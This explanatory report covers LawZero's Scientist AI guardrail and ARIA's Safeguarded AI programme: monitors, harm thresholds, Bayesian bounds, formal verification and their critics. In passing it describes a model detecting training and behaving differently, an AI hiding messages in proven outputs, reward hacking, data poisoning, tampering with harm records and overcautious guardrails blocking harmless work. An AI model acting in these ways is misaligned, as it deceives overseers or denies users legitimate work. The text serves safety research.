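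A related problem, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to be sure that a model's answers reflect what it has internally worked out. Scientist AI must express its explanations in ordinary language, and the estimator must assign them mutually consistent probabilities, so a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion should raise the training error. The authors accept that this solves only part of the problem, because a network might hold information that it can't put into words. Bengio argues that a partial solution is enough for safety because, in the limit of abundant data and computing power, people could trust confident answers and treat every "unknown" as a reason not to act, even if "unknown" sometimes concealed something the system could have worked out.

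Exact Bayesian calculation is also impossible at this scale, and real data are finite. The authors therefore propose wide safety margins and a system that is ready to withhold answers. They add that approximation errors don't by themselves create a reward for influencing the world.

A useful AI may have to search, run experiments and use tools, and a purely passive one may be unable to compete with agents. The proposal would put those activities in the scaffold, where people can inspect the code, and leave the estimator unchanged.

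### Can a very capable predictor stay free of goals?

At Bengio's talk, an audience member asked whether a system that can predict what agents will do already has the capability for agency. To forecast a skilled strategist's next move, a network may need to plan about as well as the strategist. Bengio agreed that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and then doing it. But somebody would have to choose to do that, and he is concerned about agency that nobody chose. A user who only asks whether statements are true never has to enter what he called "the agency game".

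His answer separates the ability to plan from the use of plans to pursue a goal. Whether that separation holds in a real network has to be tested. The same network would do the planning needed to predict a strategist and the reasoning needed to answer a factual question, and the design doesn't physically separate the two. Consequence invariance removes the most obvious reason for one to influence the other. That is a good reason to expect fewer unwanted goals than in a model trained on approval, but it doesn't prove there would be none.

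When asked which part of the programme was most likely to prove difficult, Bengio named the meaning of the unobserved statements. The estimator might come to use "this will harm people" for something slightly different from what people mean by it. Bengio has arguments that this shouldn't happen but can't completely rule it out, and he suggested checking the meanings against those of an ordinary language model. If the meaning of "harm" drifted far enough, the filter could pass dangerous answers even though every probability remained consistent.

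The audience also raised data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material for a model to train on. A planted web page would enter the data as a record of what somebody wrote, so the model would weigh the truth of a false claim against other explanations for the text, and an instruction hidden in the page would carry no authority. But an attacker who could corrupt the contextualization software might pass a lie off as a measurement, and Bengio and colleagues do not rule this out.

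### What researchers have measured so far

The July paper contains no experiments, so it has no model sizes or results for a trained predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is testing each component at increasing scales. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic magazine article from November 2026.

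LawZero has published experiments on ordinary language models, but these don't test the predictor, so they aren't evidence that Scientist AI works. In one study, its researchers interfered with the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, with between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, as they processed a particular sentence. The researchers either switched off some of the activity, as developers sometimes do during training, or added random noise, as developers sometimes do when a model is in use. They then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. All the models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy, and they could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of interference. If a model can detect from such traces that it is in training, it might behave differently there, which would be a reason to distrust current methods.

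*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) comes closer to the design by testing whether seven existing models already have the consistency that LawZero's training is meant to produce. Each model read a short set of records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and answered three kinds of question in separate conversations: how likely a claim was, how likely each underlying explanation was, and how likely the claim would be if a given explanation held. Potash then averaged the answers as in step 5 of the script example and compared the result with the model's direct answer about the claim.

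The two differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Within every model, larger inconsistencies were correlated with larger errors, so the check could flag unreliable answers even when the correct answer is unknown. Models that reasoned longer were no more consistent.

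Consistency on these questions is a useful test for LawZero's predictor, but passing it wouldn't by itself show that the new method is better, because two frontier models came close without LawZero's special training. Nor would it show that the predictor has no goals, since a deceptive system could also give probabilities that add up.

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests that bear on the design more directly.

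- Inspect the generator's explanations, and check whether answers about "X is true" fit with answers about "somebody said X" across different contexts.
- Ask pairs of questions that differ only in wording, language or factual form, and look for contradictions. Include subjects in which the training data consisted mostly of claims.
- Fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data with LawZero's objective, and compare its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. The full design would start from a random network, so this would be indirect evidence.
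- Train many predictors, group them by error, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in a group would refute the claim that R_shell is small.
- Within such a group, check whether the signals available to the training software predict which predictors are dangerous. If they do, training could be concentrating on the dangerous ones by accident.

The search for dangerous predictors can refute the safety claim but, according to the paper, can't certify it, because a search that finds none may just have been too weak. Researchers also can't estimate R_shell at the levels that matter by sampling a few thousand random starting networks and counting, because such networks almost never have errors as low as a well-trained predictor's.

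## Scientist AI as a guardrail on other developers' agents

LawZero plans to use its predictor first as a guardrail on other companies' agents. It wouldn't have to win customers away from the labs to do this, so it could reduce risk long before it had a competitive general system. How much it reduced risk would depend on how well the predictor distinguished harmful actions from harmless ones, and on whether companies agreed to use it.

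### One action, from proposal to verdict

Suppose a company's agent manages its customer database. An engineer tells the agent to free some disk space, and it proposes a command that would delete a folder of old backups. The check would go as follows, with invented numbers.

1. The software that runs the agent holds the command back and sends it to the guardrail, along with the engineer's instruction and a record of what the agent has done so far.
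2. The predictor estimates the probability of harm if the command runs, say 4.7%, and if it doesn't, say 0.1%. The second figure is above zero because a full disk could also damage the database.
3. The guardrail compares the increase in risk with a threshold.
4. If the increase is below the threshold, the command runs. Otherwise the guardrail blocks it and the system falls back on something safer, such as asking the agent for another proposal or sending the command to the engineer for approval.

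In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues make the comparison in log-odds. Here the odds of harm rise about 49-fold, an increase of 3.9 in log-odds, so a threshold set at a tenfold increase (2.3) would stop the command. Because a tenfold increase in the odds counts the same whether the initial risk is tiny or larger, they treat every probability below a chosen minimum as equal to that minimum. This keeps the log-odds finite and stops the guardrail from reacting to negligible risks.

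The comparison depends on inaction being the cautious choice. It usually is for a system that answers questions, but an agent that stops halfway through a database migration may leave the database in a worse state than if it had finished. Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail on an agent needs a cautious default action, and that cases where holding back is risky need a separate analysis.

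Similar guardrails already exist. *OSGuard* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a computer through its screen. An ordinary language model receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it returns a short explanation, and the agent, still in the same state, proposes a different one. LawZero's guardrail would use LawZero's own predictor instead of the ordinary model. The designers expect the predictor to be honest because training never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

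### Who defines harm and who sets the threshold

The designers' ordinary-language definition of harm will inevitably be ambiguous. If they wrote "destroys data that customers rely on", deleting an old backup might or might not count. The predictor is supposed to weight each reading by its probability, so a plausible reading on which the action is harmful raises the estimated risk.

Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it, and nobody trains the predictor to satisfy it. This argument doesn't cover the agent, however. If a developer trained its agent to avoid being blocked, that training would put the definition under the kind of pressure that Bengio and colleagues say it can't be expected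 to withstand.

The designer also sets the threshold for each action and the limit on extra risk from the whole deployment. When LawZero supplies the guardrail and another company runs the agent, it isn't obvious which of them should choose these settings. Be Giant describes the aim as giving control to the people who use and deploy AI, which suggests that a hospital or bank would choose its own. That seems sensible for harms that fall on the hospital or bank. But every false alarm hurts the company, while some of the harm that gets through may fall on other people, so companies left to themselves will probably set the threshold too leniently.

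### Why most blocks would be false alarms

Few of an agent's actions are harmful, so most of the actions that even an accurate guardrail blocks are harmless. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 out of one million actions are harmful, and a guardrail blocks 99% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. It would block 9.9 harmful actions on average and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its blocks would be correct.

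A stricter guardrail blocks actions at a lower estimated risk, so it stops more harmful actions but also more harmless ones. The table continues the invented example.

| Setting | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient (catches 50%, wrongly blocks 0.001%) | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Lenient (90%, 0.01%) | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Medium (99%, 0.1%) | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
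| Strict (99.9%, 1%) | 9.99 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Moving from the lenient to the medium setting adds about 1,000 false alarms for each extra harmful action caught, and moving from medium to strict adds about 100,000. The strict setting could still be right for an agent that controls a power station, where one missed harmful action might cause a disaster, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that tidies spreadsheets.

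An accurate predictor can still have a low share of correct blocks. If it blocks actions with a 0.1% chance of harm, 999 in 1,000 of those blocks will stop something harmless, which may be what the designers want. Accurate probabilities would also let a company block the riskiest actions outright and send doubtful ones to a person. At three minutes each, the 1,010 or so blocks at the medium setting would take about 50 hours to review, and those at the strict setting would take about 500. A reviewer who sees a hundred false alarms for every real one may also start approving blocked actions without looking at them.

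Tests of other guardrails give some idea of these drawbacks. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 learned guardrails to a coding agent and ran it 300 times on 100 tasks. Three reviewers judged the effect on each run and found that in 55 runs (18%), the user lost some harmless work that the agent could have done. According to the study, the main remaining problem was that the agent tended to give up after a block when it could safely have carried on with the rest of the task. The explanations that *OSGuard* returns to the agent are one possible remedy.

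The benefit can also be small. In *agent-risk* (2026), a gate that stopped risky runs lowered the probability of harm by only about 0.05, from 0.512. *agent-risk* also estimated the reduction by replaying logged runs and got 0.049, almost the same as the 0.050 measured live. A developer could use this method to estimate a guardrail's benefit before letting it block anything.

### A cautious bound on harm

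So far the example has assumed that the predictor's probabilities are accurate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines what a guardrail can guarantee when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. It uses the same setting as ARIA's gatekeeper, in which a checker compares each action with a model of the world and a safety specification.

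Scientist AI's proponents imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its predictions, the majority may outweigh a correct warning. If it uses the highest risk estimate, it can't underestimate the risk, because the correct member's estimate can't be higher. Real theories differ in how well they fit the evidence, so the guardrail also has to decide which are plausible enough to consider.

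The 4.7% in the database example could have come from three theories about the backup folder:

- Theory A, with a probability of 60%, is that nobody uses the folder. The chance of harm is then 0.1%.
- Theory B, with a probability of 30%, is that auditors occasionally ask for it. The chance of harm is 2%.
- Theory C, with a probability of 10%, is that the live database still reads from it. The chance of harm is 40%.

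The weighted average is 4.7%. The cautious method instead ranks the theories from most to least probable and divides each theory's probability by the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. It keeps the theories for which this ratio is at least α. The ratios for A, B and C are 1, 0.33 and 0.1. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any theory the method keeps. If α is 0.05, the guardrail keeps all three theories and the bound is 40%. If α is 0.2, it drops C and the bound falls to 2%. That is below the weighted average, so the method is cautious only when α is small enough.

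The main theorem states how small. Choose an acceptable probability δ that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory) among the kept theories

and this holds at every step and for every action the agent considers.

The proof depends on the fact that evidence rarely lowers a true theory's probability by a large factor. If the data come from that theory, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. While its probability stays above that level, it is also above α. The combined probability that the test compares it with can't exceed one, so the true theory passes the test and the guardrail keeps it. The largest estimate among the kept theories is then at least as high as the true theory's.

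The guarantee requires exact Bayesian probabilities and a list of theories that includes the true one. The list may be infinite but must be countable, and the true theory must start with a probability above zero. The observations need not be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next. The paper also proves a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. After enough data, if the guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, that theory's estimate of harm will be at least as high as the true value. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

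Such a strong guarantee can make a guardrail nearly useless. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million, and the designers wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The guardrail would then keep some extremely unlikely theories, and one of them would probably predict disaster from almost any action.

A small simulation showed this trade-off. An agent chose among ten options with unknown payoffs for up to 25 rounds, and the game ended in an explosion if any payoff exceeded a limit. The highest-payoff options were therefore also the most dangerous, much as profit can conflict with safety. Each guardrail was tested in 10,000 games. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were low. When α was close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about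 as well as a guardrail that used the plain average.

The bound has another use, which the simulation didn't test. Harm may go unrecorded if the system that records it fails. Until that happens, a theory about actual harm and one about recorded harm fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the guardrail would very probably keep both. If the true theory counted tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail could therefore block tampering before any example of it had appeared in the data.

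### What the 2026 design adds

The 2024 paper ends with six open problems: how to limit excessive caution, calculate the probabilities efficiently, find the cautious theory quickly, work with partial theories, turn a written definition of harm into something that can be assigned a probability, and allow for a learned predictor's errors. The 2026 paper proposes answers to several of them. In its design, a neural network approximates the probabilities, the generator supplies partial explanations, and the predictor treats the definition of harm as an ordinary statement. The 2026 paper also argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way, whereas the 2024 paper assumed accurate probabilities.

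But the newer guardrail estimates harm as an average over explanations, as in the 4.7% figure, instead of using the older bound, so the 2024 guarantee doesn't apply to it. Its designers have to add the caution themselves by setting a low threshold. In the simulation, a guardrail based on the plain average prevented every explosion when its threshold was low and allowed many when it was higher. LawZero has probably made the practical choice, since nobody would use a guardrail that blocks nearly everything, but the newer guardrail's safety depends more on its threshold.

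### Long tasks, weaker guardrails and delay

Risks that are acceptable one at a time can add up. If each of 25 actions in the simulation had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Agents that work for days take far more than 25 actions. In the simulation, even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed frequent explosions at a 10% threshold.

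Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the whole task a risk budget, which the guardrail could divide into a fixed allowance per action or track as a running total. They leave the details to future work. If a 200-action task had a risk budget of 1%, an equal division would allow only 0.005% per action, and such a strict threshold would cause many more false alarms. The budget also works only if the predictor can detect the risk in each action. Some steps look harmless unless they are seen as part of a sequence, so the predictor needs the agent's history as well as its latest proposal.

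A guardrail may also be less capable than the agent it checks. This matters little when the damage is easy to recognise, as when an agent is about to delete a live database, but more when only an expert could foresee the consequences. If the predictor's confidence reflected its limited ability, it would give uncertain answers about such actions, and the guardrail would block many of them, making the agent less useful. An overconfident predictor would let some harmful actions through. The gap in ability will widen if agents improve faster than LawZero's predictor does. The safety theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by limited ability.

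Checking also takes time and computing power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a task has 200 actions. A quick check of two seconds per action would add almost seven minutes. If the predictor instead spent 30 seconds on each action, considering several sets of explanations, the checks would add 100 minutes. A company could run the quick check on everything and the slow one on the most doubtful 5%, for a total of about 12 minutes. That delay would be tolerable for an overnight job, but not for an agent that talks to customers. The quick check is also more prone to contradictions, so it might miss some of the actions that most needed the slow one.

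### What a developer would need before installing it

The guardrail needs access to information about what the agent is doing. LawZero says the guardrail would analyse the "actions, responses and history" of other AI systems. A frontier lab has all of this for its own products. A bank that rents a model from a lab can record the commands its agent sends to the bank's own software, but may not see the model's full reasoning. Either would have to decide whether to let LawZero handle those records, which might contain customers' data or trade secrets, or to require that the guardrail run on its own computers.

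Unless a law requires it, developers also have to agree to let the guardrail stop actions, and commercial pressure might persuade some of them. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. If an insurer covered only companies with an independent guardrail, the guardrail could pay for itself even if it raised many false alarms. This would work better on banks and hospitals than on frontier labs, which have more staff to build their own guardrails.

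Labs already monitor their agents, so LawZero has to offer a better monitor. Its best argument is that a monitor built from the same kind of model as the agent may share the agent's blind spots or unwanted goals, and that a predictor trained differently is less likely to. Iulian Serban, who directs research and development at LawZero, calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems. LawZero has not yet published a comparison to support this claim. A fair comparison would run Scientist AI and a lab's existing monitor on the same logs, set them to raise the same number of false alarms, and count the harmful actions each caught. A lab could do this without giving LawZero control of anything. If Scientist AI caught clearly more, the lab would have a reason to install it that didn't depend on Bengio's theory of how unwanted goals arise.

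### LawZero's plans and progress by December 2026

LawZero initially planned to validate Scientist AI on open-source models, according to *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’ as a guardrail*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. Open models suit this stage because researchers can run them on their own computers and record everything the models do without a lab's permission. Good results would show that the guardrail worked on these models, but not that it could keep up with the most capable agents.

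In July 2026, Patriquin reported that the immediate goal was a tool that could be attached to existing models. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, said the organisation saw several ways people might end up using its work. She hoped to team up with companies, including the Canadian AI developer Cohere, to build LawZero's method into their systems, but did not announce a partnership. She thought an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude might come at the end. Cohere would be a plausible first partner, since it already sells its own models and the Canadian government has promoted both organisations. But a guardrail inside Cohere's products would not directly affect agents from OpenAI or Anthropic.

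LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that he would count it as a win if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. He hoped to grow the staff from about 40 to 100 within a year. Later in July, NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to develop LawZero's system (LawZero, 2026).

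No developer appears to have installed Scientist AI as a guardrail by early December 2026. Be Giant names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among the systems the guardrail is meant to monitor, but reports no agreement with either company. A lab considering the guardrail today would have no measured catch rate or false-alarm rate to compare with those of its own monitors.

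## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and why it stopped building its own models

LawZero's guardrail would estimate how likely an action is to do harm. In 2024, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to apply a stricter test, releasing an AI's output only with a mathematical guarantee that the risk was below an agreed limit. In *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), ARIA announced that it had committed £59 million over four years. In late 2025 it cancelled the £18 million award for the machine learning, and it now funds verification tools that anyone can use, including the frontier labs.

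### The three parts of a guarantee

The general approach is known as guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, three months after ARIA first published its plans. Their 17 authors included Dalrymple, then ARIA's programme director, Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded him, and Bengio, who became the programme's scientific director. A guaranteed safe system has three parts:

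- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide such a guarantee, because testers who find no faults may have missed some. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but failure rates fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

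The paper uses scales to grade how rigorous each part is. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. LawZero's guardrail, which relies on a neural network to interpret an ordinary-language definition of harm, would probably be at level 2. ARIA was aiming for a higher level, with specifications written in a formal language that people could audit line by line.

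### How a gatekeeper would release a grid controller

ARIA called its version of this checking system a gatekeeper. One use it suggested was balancing an electricity grid, which means keeping supply equal to demand at every moment. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA, so even a small improvement would be valuable. The steps below follow ARIA's 2024 thesis and 2025 call for proposals, but the grid details are invented.

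1. Engineers write a world model of the power stations, transmission lines, weather and demand. AI assistants suggest additions, and people review every change. Where the engineers can't predict a value exactly they give a range, such as an evening demand of 38 to 42 gigawatts.
2. The grid operator, regulators and representatives of the public agree on a safety specification, including how much risk of a blackout to accept.
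3. A powerful AI, sealed off from the outside world, trains a controller for the grid. It also searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A simple program checks the proof. If the proof fails, the program returns an error or a counterexample, such as a windless evening on which the controller would overload a line, and the AI tries again.
5. If the proof passes, the operator installs the controller. The powerful AI stays sealed off.
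6. A monitor compares readings from the grid with the world model. If demand reaches 43 gigawatts, outside the predicted range, a backup controller takes over. It is less efficient but safe in a wider range of conditions.

For step 2, ARIA's thesis gives an example of a specification, which in words is:

P(the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The proof must show this for every starting condition that is plausible under the world model, whereas a test covers only the conditions that testers thought to try.

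Dalrymple and colleagues argue that nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. But the AI might still hide a message or a weakness in a controller that meets the specification, so ARIA's design also calls for a proof that the solution is unique. Ammann (2025) explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the AI can then only give the one correct answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Many different controllers could probably balance a grid safely, so uniqueness may be too strict a requirement. In such cases, Ammann would settle for a limit on how much information the AI's choice could carry.

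A controller with a correct safety proof can still fail if the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a controller provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the controller will meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the controller acts every five minutes, this lower bound is 99.97% for a day (288 steps) but only about 90% for a year (roughly 105,000 steps). The monitor and backup controller are meant to prevent a model error from causing a blackout.

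The backup also makes the proof easier. The verifier can check whether the backup could still rescue the grid two steps from now, rather than prove that the main controller will be safe indefinitely. If the main controller is about to take the grid beyond rescue, the backup takes over immediately. The engineers then need reliable predictions for the next ten minutes rather than the next year, but they also need a backup they can trust completely.

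Safety costs money here too. A forecast of 30 to 50 gigawatts is more likely to be right than one of 38 to 42, but the controller would have to keep many more power stations in reserve to be provably safe across the wider range. If the engineers knew too little to give narrow ranges, the guaranteed controller might cost more to run than the existing system.

### The original plan and the £18 million award

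ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. Each was meant to disprove something that sceptics say about guaranteed safe AI.

| Original area | Sceptical claim | What ARIA planned to demonstrate | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A modelling language and proof checker that experts in other fields can use | Expanded and renamed Tooling |
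| Machine learning | A provably safe system wouldn't be economically competitive | A controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation, with proven limits on risk | Cancelled |
| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | A gatekeeper in real use by an organisation | Redirected to cybersecurity |

The 2024 thesis also had a political goal. ARIA hoped that governments and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until those systems had made the world safe enough to relax the rule. In the thesis's simplified game-theoretic model, such an agreement could hold if this period lasted less than 15 years and still delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. Otherwise, the players would do better to race. ARIA intended a successful demonstration to convince governments and companies that both conditions could be met.

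The machine-learning organisation would have connected the other two areas. It was not going to train a frontier model from scratch. ARIA expected it to take copies of existing frontier models and adapt them to four jobs:

- Represent human knowledge as explicit models of the world, including what is uncertain.
- Reason consistently about models too complex for exact calculation.
- Verify that a proposed action or plan meets a safety specification, by proof or by estimating a bound on the risk.
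- Train controllers to perform a task well, with backups that have stronger guarantees.

ARIA set aside £1 million to fund up to five small teams for three and a half months while they prepared proposals, and planned to award the £18 million to one organisation. The work would have run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants had to secure at least another £3.6 million from other sources, conditional on winning.

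ARIA cared at least as much about who ran the organisation as about its research. It allowed applicants up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for governance, funding and security. The winner had to be a nonprofit based in Britain, with excellent cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity and society. Companies and universities couldn't host the work directly, because ARIA doubted they would govern it robustly enough. But a frontier lab could have set up a separate nonprofit to apply. ARIA set these conditions because it thought the finished system could do serious harm if somebody stole or misused it.

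### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA explained the cancellation in an interview with Dalrymple on 28 November 2025. As the deadline for applications approached, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

His reason was how fast frontier AI was improving. Each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought many of the abilities ARIA wanted to fund would arrive soon "by default", so a dedicated team would add much less than he had thought when he designed the programme.

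Early in 2026, ARIA also dropped its planned second call for applications in cyber-physical systems (software that controls physical equipment such as a grid). The original aim had been to show a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. But ARIA wrote that the pace of progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do harm as well as good. If companies had judged their strongest models too dangerous to offer to everyone, a grid operator might have been able to benefit from them only through a gatekeeper. Since the companies released such models anyway, the operator had less reason to wait for one.

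If governments made restrictions like the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models permanent, the original argument for gatekeepers would regain some of its force.

Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. Her May 2026 thesis adds a third reason. ARIA now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, so it is concentrating on making society more resilient. It has moved the £18 million to the tooling work. ARIA originally planned for gatekeepers to stand between powerful AI and the world. It now assumes that many powerful systems will have no gatekeeper, and tries to make the software they might attack harder to break into.

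Evidence for Dalrymple's forecast came from a frontier lab. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how researchers worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. They proved these properties for the compiled code, the instructions that a computer runs, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that the proofs came to 180 million lines.

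This strongly supports the forecast about verification, which was one of the four jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about the other three. A software library's code is an exact description of it, whereas somebody has to work out how a grid behaves before anyone can prove anything about it. So ARIA may have been right that the labs would learn to write proofs without its help, but it may also have cancelled work on world models that nobody else will do.

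### Open tools as a way to influence labs

Instead of persuading a lab to accept a gatekeeper, ARIA now hopes labs will train their models with its open-source tools, on problems such as verifying a firewall. Those models would be better at using the tools, which would make the tools more useful to everyone else.

Dalrymple expects proof-based training to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the developer wanted. Suppose a lab rewards a model for writing a program that sorts lists, and tests the program on ten lists. The model could earn the reward by writing a program that only stores the ten correct answers. A proof checker would reject that program, because the model has to prove that the program sorts every possible list.

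But a model can also exploit a bad specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes, with a valid proof. The developer must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Such an omission is easy to notice for a sorting program but much harder for an operating system. In the 2026 thesis, ARIA acknowledges that people will need to examine specifications and assumptions carefully as AI takes over the proofs. It is funding tools to help them, for example by generating surprising cases that a specification permits.

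Much of the engineering is meant to let many AI agents work on proofs at once. Existing proof software was designed for people, who write files and check them one at a time. ARIA wants a shared database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, so that other agents can build on it without rechecking it. It also wants the database to store certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For instance, to show that a grid returns to normal after a disturbance, an AI might find a quantity that, like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl, always falls until the system settles. A verifier can check that the quantity always falls without simulating every possible disturbance.

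Besides the toolkit, ARIA is counting on the projects it funds to produce verified software that people use, and on working examples to change what researchers, regulators and standards bodies think is possible. None of this requires a lab to accept any limit on its models. A lab could train on ARIA's problems, end up with a more capable model, and release it with no more safeguards than before. Safety would then benefit mainly from better-protected software, and ARIA would also have helped the lab make that model.

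The labs may not need the toolkit, either. The main software wouldn't be finished until August or September 2027 on the timetable ARIA gave applicants in 2025, almost a year after Anthropic's result. ARIA had planned for the machine-learning organisation to maintain the software after that, but the organisation was cancelled, and the 2026 thesis lists long-term maintenance among the problems ARIA still has to solve.

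### Can a proof cover what matters?

The best-known criticism of guaranteed safe AI is that its proponents promise proofs about things nobody can model. Dickson (2024) makes this case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that a proof applies to a system of symbols, whereas the threats that matter most happen in the physical and social world.

Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs wouldn't cause its onboard software to fail. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor broke. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and he cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, missions with perfect software would still fail about 40% of the time.

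Biology is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that would check whether a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Dickson replies that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people is to simulate a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. No one could collect the data needed to start a whole-body simulation, either. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took Google's scientists years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

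Dickson also doubts that AI will help soon enough. He accepts that it will get better at finding proofs, but thinks the bottlenecks are modelling the world and specifying harm. The Anthropic result is consistent with this, since its proofs were about code.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For the grid controller, it is enough to establish that demand will stay below 42 gigawatts. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that could happen along with some things that couldn't. She says that one could rule out infection by a virus without simulating a body, by checking that none of the virus's proteins could interact with proteins on the surface of human cells in a way that lets it in. Such a check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she admits that it is too hard for current science.

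This answers Dickson's claim that only a complete simulation would be enough, but it narrows the guarantee. A virus that can't enter human cells might still destroy crops, and a DNA sequence might encode a toxin. Someone would have to anticipate each additional kind of harm and build a separate model for it.

A commenter on Dickson's post objects that he attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one his opponents made. Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest building a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That seems much more achievable, since the machine would only have to recognise particular sequences and wouldn't need to predict what they do. But their paper also contains the broader proposal that Dickson criticises.

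Ammann agrees that the approach suits some problems better than others. It works best where the science is solid and the system doesn't behave chaotically, as with electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

Ammann says that guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems capable enough to manipulate the people who talk to them. One commenter asks how anybody could build a sound model of human psychology. Ammann's design mostly avoids the need for one by keeping people away from the dangerous system and giving them only its verified outputs. That could work for a grid controller, but it gives up the conversations and open-ended office work that most people use AI for.

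Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, complains that supporters point to well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. He calls the approach "vaporware" and wants a demonstration. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he welcomes verified software but says that it can't replace work on AI safety, and that offering it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

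Dickson's last objection is that a customer can't easily tell whether a valid proof describes the machine in front of her or a slightly different one with a hidden fault. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods for tying a proof to a particular system, though she accepts that the customer must then trust the hardware. ARIA's 2026 thesis treats this as an open problem.

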